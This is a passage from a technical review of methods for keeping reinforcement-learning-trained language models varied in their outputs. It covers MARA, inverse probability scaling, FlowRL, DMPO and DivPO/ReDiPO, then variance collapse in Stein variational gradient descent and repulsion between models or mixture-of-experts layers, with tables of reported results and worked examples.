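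In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give the two numbers almost equally often while keeping the required format. A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot prompts with a reward model, then tested it on the 100 hand-picked NoveltyBench prompts. A second reward model, not used in training, scored the quality of the answers. The baselines included RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO.

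| Training | Quality | Wording (EAD) | Embedding distance | Distinct answers in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA improved quality and made the wording more varied, but its answers were no more varied in meaning than the baselines', as measured by embedding distance. The number of distinct answers rose clearly only in the forward-KL version. The reverse-KL version's gain over RLOO was about one standard error.

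### Dividing the reward by an outcome's frequency

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, removes the multiplication by pᵢ that lets a common outcome gain probability faster than rarer ones. The method divides each sample's reward by the share of its group that reached the same outcome, then continues with ordinary GRPO. It requires a rule for extracting an outcome from each text, such as the final answer to a problem.

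Suppose 12 of 16 answers reach correct outcome A, 3 reach correct outcome B, and 1 is wrong. Each A answer now earns 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B answer earns 1/0.1875, or 5.33, so A and B each earn 16 in total. To keep rare outcomes from causing huge updates, the method never divides by less than a floor ε.

In the simplified model without a KL penalty, training now settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. This works well when bad outcomes earn nothing, but if they earn even a little, a large number of them can together take most of the probability. For example, a hundred poor outcomes with a reward of 0.1 each would get 83% of the probability, leaving 17% for two good outcomes with a reward of 1 each.

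The main language-model test used HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several hypotheses fit the same observations and all the valid ones are known. The score is the share of valid hypotheses that appear among a model's samples.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| FlowRL | 13% | 27% | 11% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 44% | 90% | 61% |

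These gains are large but depend on the settings. On causal graphs, with ε = 0.2, the score was 18% with groups of 4, 44% with groups of 16, 26% with groups of 32 and 42% with groups of 64. Small groups give crude estimates of frequency, and large ones can contain very rare outcomes with unstable weights. Neither problem obviously explains why the score dropped at 32 and recovered at 64. The 44% in the table is the best result from this search over settings.

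### Sampling in proportion to reward

FlowRL, the other baseline in the table, comes from work on generative flow networks (GFlowNets). Researchers train these networks to generate objects with probability proportional to their reward, rather than to find the best one.

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI agenda favours this approach. Its goal is a system that tracks its uncertainty about competing explanations, so collapsing onto one would defeat the purpose. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes replacing mode-seeking reinforcement learning with reward-proportional sampling as a central piece of the plan. It also lists as an open problem how to check efficiently whether a trained GFlowNet samples in the right proportions, which is difficult because the ideal distribution is itself hard to sample from.

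Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted the method to language-model reasoning. Their starting point is a squared error for each sampled answer:

(log Z + log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − b · r(y))²

Here Z is a normalizing number that a small extra network estimates for each prompt, and b sets the weight on reward. If the error is zero for every answer, then π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(b · r(y)) / Z. This is the KL-penalized target with β equal to 1/b. Zhu and colleagues set b to 15, which corresponds to a β of about 0.067. FlowRL's target therefore differs from that of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but it has the same form as the target with one, so tied answers keep their 15 to 1 odds.

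The loss that Zhu and colleagues use in practice also divides both log-probabilities by the answer's length to keep training stable, which makes the target distribution much sharper. For two answers of 1,000 tokens, a reward gap of 0.1 adds 1,500 to the log odds instead of 1.5. A few hundred training steps may not get close to this optimum, but the theory no longer guarantees a broad spread over good answers.

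Evidence for FlowRL is mixed. Zhu and colleagues report mathematics scores 10.0% above GRPO's, along with more varied solutions. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found a lower mathematics average for FlowRL (40.2%) than for GRPO (42.5%). *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing the estimate of Z with random noise did not reduce accuracy, which was 36.2% with noise and 35.6% with the trained network. In Zhu and colleagues' training logs, 55 of 421 steps had exploding gradients. Liu and colleagues instead estimate Z from the answers already sampled for each prompt, and their version trained stably on models with up to 235 billion parameters. Their main results measure accuracy and coding ratings rather than variety.

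Li and colleagues propose distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), which applies the same idea within each group of sampled answers. DMPO gives each answer a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where α controls how even the shares are. It then computes the model's shares from each answer's average log-probability per token and adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss.

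The DMPO paper attributes collapse to reverse KL, but its own derivation suggests that the cause is the target distribution. Without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, the target puts all its probability on the best answer, and forward KL would lead to the same result. DMPO's main change is to set α to 1/15 instead of effectively zero. It also shares FlowRL's length problem, because making shares computed from per-token averages match the target can require enormous differences between the probabilities of whole answers.

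Li and colleagues tested DMPO on hard optimization puzzles, such as finding a short route through many cities, and scored each solution against one from a standard algorithm. DMPO reached an average of 43.1% of the standard solution's quality on puzzles presented as images, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, and 43.9% on text puzzles, compared with 40.1%. When the researchers took up to 16 samples per puzzle, DMPO's score rose to 58.3% and GRPO's to 51.9%. They infer that DMPO's solutions are more varied, but they do not count distinct solutions, and the DMPO model's token probabilities were more concentrated than GRPO's. The matching term without the GRPO loss scored 38.5% on image puzzles, almost the same as GRPO alone.

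### Choosing training pairs for variety

A developer can also encourage variety by changing which answers go into the pairs for DPO. In Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, the preferred answer is the most unusual of the high-scoring ones, and the rejected answer is the most typical of the low-scoring ones. An answer can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because its words are rare among the samples, or because another language model rates it as different.

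When asked for random personas, each with a name, a city and a job, the best model trained with Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) produced attributes that were 54% unique, compared with 9% after ordinary DPO. On a task that asked for five words for a story, DivPO's output was 74.6% more varied than DPO's, with a 6.4% drop in quality.

*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) introduces ReDiPO, a method that uses the base model to recover answers that post-training made rare. ReDiPO samples from both the base model and the aligned one, and has the aligned model rewrite the base model's answers in its own style. After removing unsafe and poor answers, it pairs answers that have similar reward scores and marks as preferred the one in each pair whose closest neighbour in embedding space is farther away.

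On NoveltyBench, ReDiPO raised the number of distinct answers in ten samples from 2.6 to 6.0 for Qwen3-4B (a 134% gain), from 5.6 to 7.4 for Olmo 3 7B (33%), and from 5.2 to 7.4 for Llama 3.1 8B (44%). Samuel and colleagues also ran DivPO, using low probability to measure how unusual an answer was, and the counts changed by 0%, −6% and −4%. ReDiPO mostly preserved quality, although Llama's score on the formatting test IFEval fell from 74% to 68%.

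### Can these methods recognize a paraphrase?

A possible objection to all these alternatives is that they even out the probabilities of strings without accounting for whether two strings mean the same thing. Suppose a model can write 990 acceptable sentences that compare time to a river and 10 that compare it to a worm. If all 1,000 are equally likely, the river still appears 99% of the time. A repulsion term with a good similarity measure would treat the river sentences as near-copies and push the model away from them.

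The objection applies most clearly to MARA. Its bonus depends only on how improbable a text is, so a familiar idea in odd wording can get as large a bonus as a new idea. This fits the results on chatbot prompts, where wording became more varied but embedding distance did not increase. GX-Chen and colleagues also applied MARA to a model that writes molecules as strings of characters. On one task, it produced 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but the number of structurally distinct groups was no higher (59 versus 67). The main evidence against the objection is the forward-KL version's 4.6 distinct answers on NoveltyBench. The objection also applies to FlowRL and DMPO, because they too use only rewards and the probabilities of whole texts.

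DivPO's results depend on how it measures unusualness. Low probability worked as the measure for personas and five-word lists, where a different string usually means different content. It failed in Samuel and colleagues' test, where most answers were longer and a text could be improbable just because of its phrasing. ReDiPO avoids this problem by comparing embeddings, so it does use a similarity measure, but at the earlier stage of choosing the data. When Samuel and colleagues chose the pairs at random instead, Olmo 3's count was 5.8, close to the original 5.6.

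Inverse probability scaling is also an exception, because its outcome rule determines which texts count as the same. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Making all paths equally likely would still favour the first destination five to one. Policies trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached the first destination nearly every time, while those trained with inverse probability scaling reached the two about equally often. They still used only some of the paths to each. The method is in effect a repulsion term whose kernel is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 for all others.

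When a program can extract the outcome from the text, such a rule may be the only similarity measure a developer needs. However, it ignores degrees of difference, so two molecules that differ by one atom count as fully distinct. Stories have no comparable rule, so a developer has to rely on an embedding or a classifier to decide which ones are alike.

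## How repulsion between particles works, and why it weakens in high dimensions

Particles can bunch together even when the target distribution they represent is broad. The repulsion in Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) works well in low dimensions, but in high dimensions the particles end up with a small fraction of the spread they should have. Researchers have given two explanations for this problem, called variance collapse.

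### Deriving the update

Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, start from the KL divergence KL(q ‖ p), where p is the target and q is the distribution of the particles. Suppose every point x moves a small distance in a direction φ(x). The divergence then falls at the rate

average over q of [φ(x) · ∇log p(x) + div φ(x)]

The gradient ∇log p(x) gives the direction in which log-probability rises fastest, so the first part measures how quickly the movement raises the points' log-probability. The second part, the divergence of φ, measures how quickly the movement spreads neighbouring points apart.

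Liu and Wang look for the φ that makes this rate as large as possible. With no restriction on φ, the answer depends on the density of q, which a handful of points does not have. They therefore allow only smooth functions built from a kernel k, and the best φ then has an exact formula. For n particles it is

φ(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ [k(xⱼ, x) ∇log p(xⱼ) + ∇ₓⱼ k(xⱼ, x)]

At each step, every particle xᵢ moves to xᵢ + ε φ(xᵢ), where ε is the step size. The first term of φ, the driving force, moves a particle uphill along an average of all the particles' gradients, with similar particles weighted most. The second term, the repulsive force, pushes particles apart. With the usual radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2h)), each other particle xⱼ pushes x directly away with a force of k(xⱼ, x)(x − xⱼ)/(nh). The bandwidth h sets how far the kernel reaches.

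Multiplying p by a constant does not change ∇log p. SVGD therefore never needs a normalizing number such as ζ.

With one particle, the kernel score is k(x, x) = 1 and its gradient is zero. Only ∇log p(x) remains, so the particle climbs to the nearest peak, or mode, and stops. Each particle in a large set does the same when h is close to zero, because the particles barely affect one another. If h is very large, every pair has a score near 1 and the repulsion also vanishes, but all the particles receive the same push and move as a rigid group. Most users choose h from the median distance between particles and recompute it as the particles move.

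### One step by hand

In one example, the target is a standard normal, N(0,1), so ∇log p(x) = −x. Two particles are at 0.9 and 1.1, with h = 1 and a step size of 0.1. Their kernel score is exp(−0.2²/2) = 0.980. The driving force on the particle at 0.9 is (−0.9 − 0.980 × 1.1)/2 = −0.989, and the repulsive force on it is −0.2 × 0.980/2 = −0.098.

| | Particle at 0.9 | Particle at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
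| Driving force | −0.989 | −0.991 |
| Repulsive force | −0.098 | +0.098 |
| Total | −1.087 | −0.893 |
| New position | 0.791 | 1.011 |

Both particles move toward the peak at zero, while the gap between them widens from 0.20 to about 0.22.

Averaging the gradients contributes about as much to the gap as the repulsion does. If each particle followed only its own gradient, the two would move to 0.81 and 0.99, and the gap would shrink to 0.18. The averaged gradient pulls both particles almost equally, which by itself keeps the gap at 0.20. The repulsion then widens it to 0.22.

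If the steps continue, the particles settle at about −0.74 and 0.74. For two particles at −a and a with a kernel score of κ, the driving force pulls each one inward by (1 − κ)a/2 and the repulsion pushes it outward by κa. The two forces are equal when κ = 1/3, which happens when the particles are 1.48 apart. With more particles and dimensions, the same balance leads to variance collapse.

### Too little spread

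The usual test for variance collapse is a standard Gaussian in D dimensions, where every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. In *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, Zhuo, Liu and colleagues (2018) ran SVGD on this target with 50, 100 and 200 particles, which started much too widely spread. The particles ended with the right mean, but their variance was too small, and the shortfall grew with D.

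Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Particle-based Variational Inference with Preconditioned Functional Gradient Flow*, report an average variance per coordinate of 0.35 in 20 dimensions, 0.18 in 40, 0.12 in 60 and 0.04 in 100, where the correct value is always 1. *Convergence Aspects of Hybrid Kernel SVGD* (2025) still lists this shortfall as a known weakness of ordinary SVGD.

This kind of error is easy to miss because the particles' average can be accurate even when their spread is wrong. In *Grassmann Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used SVGD to reconstruct a random path from 20 noisy observations, a 100-dimensional problem. The estimated path was accurate, but the uncertainty range around it was too narrow.

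### Explanation 1: the repulsion fades

Zhuo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the repulsive force. They prove that its largest coordinate is at most

average over y of [(2/e) · ‖x − y‖∞ / ‖x − y‖²]

where y is another particle, ‖x − y‖∞ is the largest difference in any one coordinate, and ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance. The bound holds for every bandwidth. At a fixed distance r, the factor exp(−r²/(2h))/h is largest when h = r²/2, where it equals 2/(e r²), so no choice of h can do better.

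For two independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the squared distance is about 2D. The largest coordinate difference grows much more slowly, from about 3.9 in 100 dimensions to about 5.7 in 10,000. The bound is therefore

- 0.736 × 3.9 / 200 ≈ 0.014 in 100 dimensions
- 0.736 × 5.7 / 20,000 ≈ 0.0002 in 10,000 dimensions

So the limit on the repulsion falls by a factor of nearly 70, while the largest coordinate of the target's gradient, −x, rises from just under 3 to about 4. Zhuo and colleagues measured the two forces at the start of their runs and found that the repulsion weakened as D grew, while the driving force hardly changed.

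### Explanation 2: the driving force is biased

Weak repulsion is harmful because the driving force does not weaken equally. In *Understanding the Variance Collapse of SVGD in High Dimensions*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) attribute variance collapse to a bias in the driving force that comes from SVGD's deterministic updates. They made this argument in a 2019 workshop paper, *Towards Characterizing the High-dimensional Bias of Kernel-based Particle Inference Algorithms*.

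The argument rests on comparing SVGD with MMD-descent, an algorithm that minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), another measure of the difference between two distributions. The two algorithms have identical repulsive forces, but MMD-descent's driving force is an average over the target distribution instead of over the current particles. This makes MMD-descent useless in practice, because the particles are seldom needed when that average can be computed. On the standard Gaussian, however, it recovers the right variance in high dimensions with the same repulsion, so weak repulsion can't be the whole explanation for SVGD's failure to do so.

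SVGD estimates its driving force from gradients at a limited number of points, and this estimate is very noisy in high dimensions. For a standard Gaussian, its mean squared error grows in proportion to the dimension D, while the error of the kernel-gradient estimate that MMD-descent can use shrinks in proportion to 1/D. If each step used a new sample, the errors would average out and the noise would only slow the particles down. But SVGD uses the same particles at every step, and each particle's position depends on all the earlier errors.

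The workshop paper tests the two factors separately. When the algorithm kept extra particles to estimate the driving force, the variance was correct as long as the number of extra particles grew in proportion to the dimension D. When it drew a fresh set of particles at every step and moved them through all the previous updates, ten particles were enough. Both fixes take too much computation for real use, the first because it needs so many particles and the second because its computation grows with the square of the number of steps.

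### How particle number and dimension interact

The same research also gives a formula for the final variance. It assumes a standard Gaussian target, an RBF kernel, particles that are nearly perpendicular to one another and about equally far from the centre, and fewer particles than dimensions. The variance then approaches

n / ((e − 1) D)

or about 0.58 n/D. Fifty particles in 1,000 dimensions would have a variance of 0.03. When n exceeds D, the measured variance approaches 1 from below as more particles are added.

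The balance from the two-particle example is enough to reproduce this formula, and it also shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose n particles have an average position of zero and every pair is equally far apart, with kernel score κ. The forces on a particle at x are then

- driving force: −(1 − κ) x / n
- repulsive force: κ x / h

The driving force has this form because each particle's own gradient gets the full score of 1, while the other gradients mostly cancel. The force therefore stays at about 1/n in any dimension. The repulsion falls as 1/D, as Zhuo and colleagues found, because squared distances grow in proportion to D and h has to grow at the same rate to keep κ the same. With a fresh and very large sample, a particle's own gradient would have no special weight, and the driving force would fall as 1/D too.

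The two accounts are therefore compatible descriptions of what happens, but they disagree about what is wrong and so about what to fix. The comparison with MMD-descent indicates that the driving force is at fault. If so, strengthening the repulsion, the natural fix if the repulsion itself were at fault, only offsets one error with another.

The forces balance when h = nκ/(1 − κ). Setting the bandwidth so that κ = 1/e for typical pairs gives the formula above. Liu and colleagues used another popular rule, which divides the squared median distance by 2 ln n, so that κ = 1/n for typical pairs. The final variance is then only about (ln n)/D. For the 500 particles in their Gaussian test, that is 0.31 in 20 dimensions, 0.16 in 40, 0.10 in 60 and 0.06 in 100. Dong and colleagues followed the same set-up and measured values close to these, although 500 particles in 20 dimensions are not all equally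 far apart. Under this rule, doubling the number of particles from 500 to 1,000 would raise the variance by only about a tenth.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to multiply the repulsive force by a constant. In the Gaussian example with 50 particles in 1,000 dimensions, a factor of about 34 would restore the correct variance. But the right factor depends on the number of particles, the dimension, the bandwidth and the target, so a user can calculate it only when the answer is already known. If there were enough particles that no correction was needed, the same factor would spread them far too widely.

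Zhuo and colleagues instead split the problem into smaller ones. If each coordinate of the target distribution depends directly on only a few others, the kernel for that coordinate can ignore the rest, so it compares particles in only a few dimensions. Their method requires the user to know which coordinates depend on which, and few people could specify this for the weights of a neural network.

#### Projections

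A kernel can also compare particles after projecting them onto fewer dimensions. *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Gong, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) introduced sliced SVGD, which compares particles along one line at a time and searches for the lines along which the particles and the target differ most. On a standard Gaussian target, the variance of its particles stayed about the same as the dimension increased, while the variance with ordinary SVGD fell.

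Liu and colleagues found that sliced SVGD can err in the other direction, overestimating the variance of their Gaussian and severely overestimating the uncertainty of a logistic regression. Their own method, Grassmann SVGD, projects onto subspaces of a chosen dimension, m, and moves the subspaces during the run, with some added randomness so that they don't get stuck. Its variance estimate stayed near 1 for small m. With m = 5 it was slightly low, because variance collapse had begun inside the five-dimensional subspaces.

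Each step of Grassmann SVGD takes about Mm times as much computation as a step of sliced SVGD, where M is the number of subspaces, usually 20 in these experiments. The user also has to choose m. The best value was 1 or 2 for a mixture whose peaks differed in only two dimensions, and around 10 for the logistic regression. Liu and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and leave the choice as an open question. They expect the method to work best when the target differs from the starting distribution in only a few directions.

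#### A better-suited class of movements

Dong and colleagues attribute the weaker repulsion in high dimensions to the RBF kernel. The kernel determines which movements φ the particles can make, and moving one Gaussian onto another requires only a linear φ. In 20 dimensions, SVGD reached a variance of 0.35 with an RBF kernel and 1.01 with a linear kernel.

A linear kernel is a poor general solution, however. It can stretch, rotate and shift a cloud of particles but cannot split it between two peaks. Its second term also pushes particles away from the origin rather than from one another. The good result depends on having more particles than dimensions. With fewer, a linear kernel gives the particles a variance of 1 in the directions they span and none in the rest, so the average variance is about n/D.

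Dong and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to supply φ. Its training objective replaces pairwise repulsion with a reward for movements that spread points out. The variance was 0.97 or higher in every test from 20 to 100 dimensions. On a mixture of four Gaussians in 100 dimensions, the energy distance between the particles and the target was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for Grassmann SVGD and 0.396 for SVGD. The computation grows in proportion to n rather than n², which helps when there are many particles. But the user has to train the network throughout the run and choose its size, the number of training steps per update and a scaling matrix. If the particles were whole language models, the network's input and output would each be a vector with one entry for every weight in the language model.

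#### Noise

Priser, Bianchi and Salim (2024), in *Long-time asymptotics of noisy SVGD outside the population limit*, add a small random step and an extra pull along the particle's own gradient to every SVGD update. This addition is a step of the Langevin algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution by a random walk. They prove that after enough steps, the distribution of the particles approaches the target as the number of particles increases, so variance collapse disappears in the limit.

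Their analysis also explains why no such proof exists for ordinary SVGD. If all the particles sit exactly on the same peak, they never move, because the gradient there is zero and identical particles do not repel each other. Any amount of noise is enough to get them moving. In their experiments, the variance of noisy SVGD approached 1 as they added particles, while that of ordinary SVGD fell toward zero as the dimension grew.

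The theorem gives no convergence rate and no rule for choosing the amount of noise. It also doesn't establish that the repulsion helps, because the Langevin algorithm can sample from the target with no interaction between particles. Comparing noisy SVGD with the same number of independent Langevin runs would test whether the repulsion helps.

### Unlimited particles can still be slow

Using more particles reduces variance collapse but does not remove every effect of dimension. *Quantitative Local Convergence of Mean-Field Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2026) studies the ideal case of infinitely many particles and infinitely small steps. Earlier work had proved that the particles eventually reach the target in this case, but had not shown how fast.

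They assume that the particles start close to the target and that the space wraps around at its edges. After a time t, the KL divergence is then at most of the order of

t^(−γ/(s − 1))

Here γ measures how smooth the target and starting distributions are, roughly by how many derivatives they have, and s measures how strongly the kernel smooths. A usable algorithm needs a kernel whose gradient stays finite, which requires s to be at least (D + 1)/2. The kernel therefore has to smooth more as the dimension D grows, and convergence slows unless the target becomes smoother too.

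For a target with smoothness γ = 15 and the smallest usable s, the exponent is −3 in 11 dimensions, so reducing the divergence by a factor of 1,000 requires running about 10 times as long. In 29 dimensions the exponent is about −1.07, and the same reduction requires running about 630 times as long. The theorem doesn't cover a target of this smoothness in 30 or more dimensions. Chizat and colleagues conclude that the guarantee degrades exponentially with dimension for targets of fixed smoothness, although this relies on a conjecture that their rate is the best possible.

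The result also affects the choice of kernel. Gaussian-like kernels such as the RBF kernel smooth so strongly that fine differences between the particles and the target disappear extremely slowly. Chizat and colleagues recommend kernels that have a sharp point at zero distance and fall linearly as two particles separate. Their experiments cover only one and two dimensions, so they don't test this advice in high dimensions, where variance collapse is severe.

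### Missing a peak altogether

A separate failure, which can occur even in low dimensions, is that particles have the right spread around one peak but miss all the others. In *Annealed Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) ran SVGD on a one-dimensional mixture of five Gaussians, and every particle ended up at the peak nearest the starting point. On a two-dimensional grid of 16 peaks, the particles found only the four around their starting position. In another two-dimensional test, varying the bandwidth from 0.001 to 100 did not help.

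The forces in SVGD depend very little on distant peaks. Suppose the target is an equal mixture of Gaussians centred at 0 and 10, each with variance 1. For a particle at 1, the gradient is −1 plus a contribution from the far peak of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Repulsion spreads the particles around the first peak until the forces balance and the particles stop moving.

The gradient near a peak also hardly depends on how much probability the peak holds. If the mixture were split 99 to 1 instead of evenly, the forces on particles at either peak would barely change. Consistent with this, D'Angelo and Fortuin also observed that even when SVGD found several peaks, the number of particles at each one depended more on where the particles had started than on the peak's true share of the probability.

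Their remedy is annealing, which multiplies the driving force by a number that rises from near 0 to 1 during the run. Repulsion dominates early on, so the particles spread widely before the driving force draws them to the peaks. Multiplying the driving force by 0.1, for example, is equivalent to replacing the target p with p^0.1, which flattens it much as a high sampling temperature would. Because the multiplier ends at 1, the final steps use the true target.

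With annealing, the particles found all five peaks in one dimension and all 16 in two, and approximately matched the shares of unequal peaks. D'Angelo and Fortuin also tested five Gaussians in 100 dimensions, using 5,000 particles and 120,000 steps. Ordinary SVGD and annealing with a linearly increasing multiplier both ended at a single peak. Annealing reached all five peaks when the schedule either made one sharp switch from spreading to climbing or repeated the cycle several times.

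Annealing requires a long run and a schedule that suits the problem. It also offers little protection against variance collapse, because the run ends with ordinary SVGD. The 100-dimensional test had 50 times as many particles as dimensions, a far more favourable ratio than in any setting where the particles are large networks.

Noise can in principle solve both problems, since a random walk always has some chance of leaving a peak. But leaving can take an extremely long time when the region between two peaks has very low probability, and the theorem for noisy SVGD does not bound that time.

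### Two checks to run

#### The ratio of the two forces

Zhuo and colleagues tracked the size of each force during their runs. Anyone who adds a repulsion term can log both sizes too, but the ratio between them is easy to misread. In the worked step, the repulsion was only a tenth as strong as the driving force, yet the particles moved apart because nearly all of the driving force moved both in the same direction.

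A better ratio counts only the part of each force that changes the spread. We find this part by subtracting the average force and measuring what remains along the line from the particles' average position to each particle. In the worked step, the repulsion is 0.098 outward and the pull is 0.001 inward.

The ratio is most informative at the first step of a run that starts from true samples of a known distribution. A ratio near 1 at that step means that the particles will roughly keep their correct spread, and a ratio below 1 means that they will contract. Once the particles have stopped moving, the two forces are equal and opposite by definition, so the ratio is 1 whether or not the variance has collapsed. With far fewer particles than dimensions, the balance described above implies that the first-step ratio also roughly predicts the final variance on a standard Gaussian.

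#### Recovery of a known distribution

The second check is to run the whole algorithm on a target distribution whose properties are known, with the same number of particles, dimensions, kernel and bandwidth rule as in the real application. A standard Gaussian can be used to test for variance collapse. The particles should start from a different distribution, as they did in the tests by Zhuo and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, because an algorithm that barely moves them will pass if they start as samples from the target.

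A mixture of well-separated peaks with unequal shares of the probability tests for missed modes. All the particles should start near one peak, and the share that ends up at each peak should match that peak's share of the probability. A single overall score is not enough for either test. For example, Liu and colleagues found that the energy distance hardly responds to errors in the correlations between coordinates, so they also compared covariance matrices.

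Passing a test in 100 dimensions is weak evidence that a method will work in 10,000. If the particles are eight copies of a billion-parameter model, and the kernel compares all their weights, the formula for the standard Gaussian gives a variance about five billionths of the correct value.

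## Applying repulsion to whole models or to experts inside one model

The most literal way to apply SVGD to language models is to treat each set of weights as a particle and train several models that repel one another. Researchers first tried this on small control and image networks, and later on the experts inside one language model and on sets of small adapters that share a language model. Where they measured the effect, the models, experts or adapters came to differ in whatever the kernel compared, which was not always something a user would value.

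### Policies as particles

In reinforcement learning, a policy is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot controller or a language model. Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Stein Variational Policy Gradient*, train a set of policies toward the distribution

q(θ) ∝ q₀(θ) · exp(J(θ)/α)

Here θ is a policy's weights, J(θ) is its average reward, q₀ is a prior over weights, and α sets how strongly reward counts. The formula resembles the KL-penalized target, but it describes a distribution over weights instead of answers. The SVGD update moves the policies, so similar policies share their reward gradients and repel one another. When α is very small, reward dominates, and policies that start far apart train almost independently.

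Liu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated balancing tasks, using two standard learning algorithms, and kept the best policy from each set. With the simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, the best policy scored 427 on the first task, compared with 391 for the best of the same number of independent policies. On the second task the scores were −320 and −797. With the other algorithm the final scores were close, but on the first task the interacting policies came near their best score in 171 episodes, compared with 474 for the independent policies. Sharing gradients could explain the faster learning even without repulsion. The best policy's score is also a poor measure of variety, because it would be just as high if all the other policies were copies of that one.

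The target itself allows output collapse because it favours every set of weights that earns a high average reward. A model that always names its doctor Amelia may earn one, so a set of models could match the target perfectly and still all tell the same story.

### Different weights, same behaviour

Liu and colleagues used an RBF kernel on the distance between weights, which is a poor guide to differences in behaviour. Consider a tiny network with two hidden units that computes

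a₁ · max(0, w₁x) + a₂ · max(0, w₂x)

A two-unit network with weights (w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂) = (1, 2, −1, 5) gives exactly the same outputs as one with weights (−1, 5, 1, 2), because the two units have only swapped places, but the two weight vectors are 5.1 apart. Repulsion can push two models' weights far apart in this way without changing their outputs.

*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) addresses this by moving the kernel to function space. The method runs every member of the ensemble on the same batch of inputs, compares their outputs, and converts the resulting push into changes to the weights. It also drops SVGD's averaging of gradients, so each member follows its own. In the simplest version on weights, member θᵢ moves along

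∇log p(θᵢ) − Σⱼ ∇_θᵢ k(θᵢ, θⱼ) / Σⱼ k(θᵢ, θⱼ)

The function-space version applies the same idea to the outputs. In a small regression test with two clusters of data, the function-space members disagreed in the gap between the clusters, as they should have, while members trained with weight-space methods agreed too closely there.

The larger tests used image classifiers. The table gives accuracy and a disagreement ratio, which is the members' disagreement on unfamiliar images divided by their disagreement on ordinary test images.

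| Training | FashionMNIST accuracy | Ratio | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 91.1% | 6.39 | 85.6% | 1.67 |
| SVGD on weights | 91.1% | 6.40 | 85.1% | 1.57 |
| Repulsion between weights | 91.2% | 6.38 | 85.9% | 1.66 |
| Repulsion between outputs | 91.3% | 6.89 | 84.9% | 1.75 |
| Different hyperparameters | 91.2% | 7.06 | 84.7% | 1.69 |

Repelling weights gave about the same ratio as independent training. Repelling outputs raised the ratio on both datasets but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.7 points. Giving each member different training settings, without repulsion, raised the ratio even more on FashionMNIST. The ratio is an imperfect measure of variety, because it also rises if members agree more on ordinary images.

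For language models, the equivalent would be to compare the members' next-token probabilities on the same text. The best-known recent attempt compares something else.

### Experts as particles

Dia's Variational Proximal Policy Optimization (VP₂O) treats the experts in each layer of a mixture-of-experts model as the particles. Dia argues that distances between full sets of weights are too unreliable in high dimensions and compares one direction per expert instead. The method works as follows:

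1. For each expert i, take the matrix Wᵢ that produces its output, and find the output direction pᵢ that this matrix amplifies most. The program starts from a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by WᵢᵀWᵢ, and rescales it to length 1 each time.
2. Score the similarity Kᵢⱼ of two experts as the cosine between pᵢ and pⱼ, times a constant.
3. Measure how often the router activates each pair of experts on the same token.
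4. For pairs that are often active together, share gradients, weighted by similarity. This is the attraction.
5. For pairs that are rarely active together, add a repulsion term with a weight λ of 0.1.

If gⱼ is expert j's ordinary reward gradient, the combined update for expert i is

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ gⱼ + λ Σⱼ βᵢⱼ ∇_Wᵢ Kᵢⱼ

where αᵢⱼ and βᵢⱼ are zero except for the pairs in steps 4 and 5 respectively. The split resolves a conflict. Experts that handle related tokens may need to be similar, and ordinary SVGD would push them apart.

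VP₂O also adds an orthogonality loss, which penalizes overlap between the outputs of experts active on the same token. VP₂O replaces GRPO's usual limits on the size of each update with limits on how far the expert directions and the output distribution may move.

The kernel depends only on an expert's weights, not on what the expert does with a particular input, although Dia describes it as functional. Its sign is also arbitrary. If p is the direction that a matrix amplifies most, so is −p, and the random starting vector determines which one the program finds. Two identical experts could therefore score as perfectly similar or as exact opposites. Squaring the cosine would remove this ambiguity.

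A more basic problem is that an expert transforms only some of the tokens in one layer and doesn't produce whole answers. The router chooses experts based on the text so far, so two draws from the same prompt use the same experts until sampling picks different tokens. In an ensemble, however, a user can draw one answer from the first model and the next from the second. Making experts more different could still change the distribution of answers, but it could just as well make the model better at producing the answer it already gives most often.

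### The sign of the repulsion term

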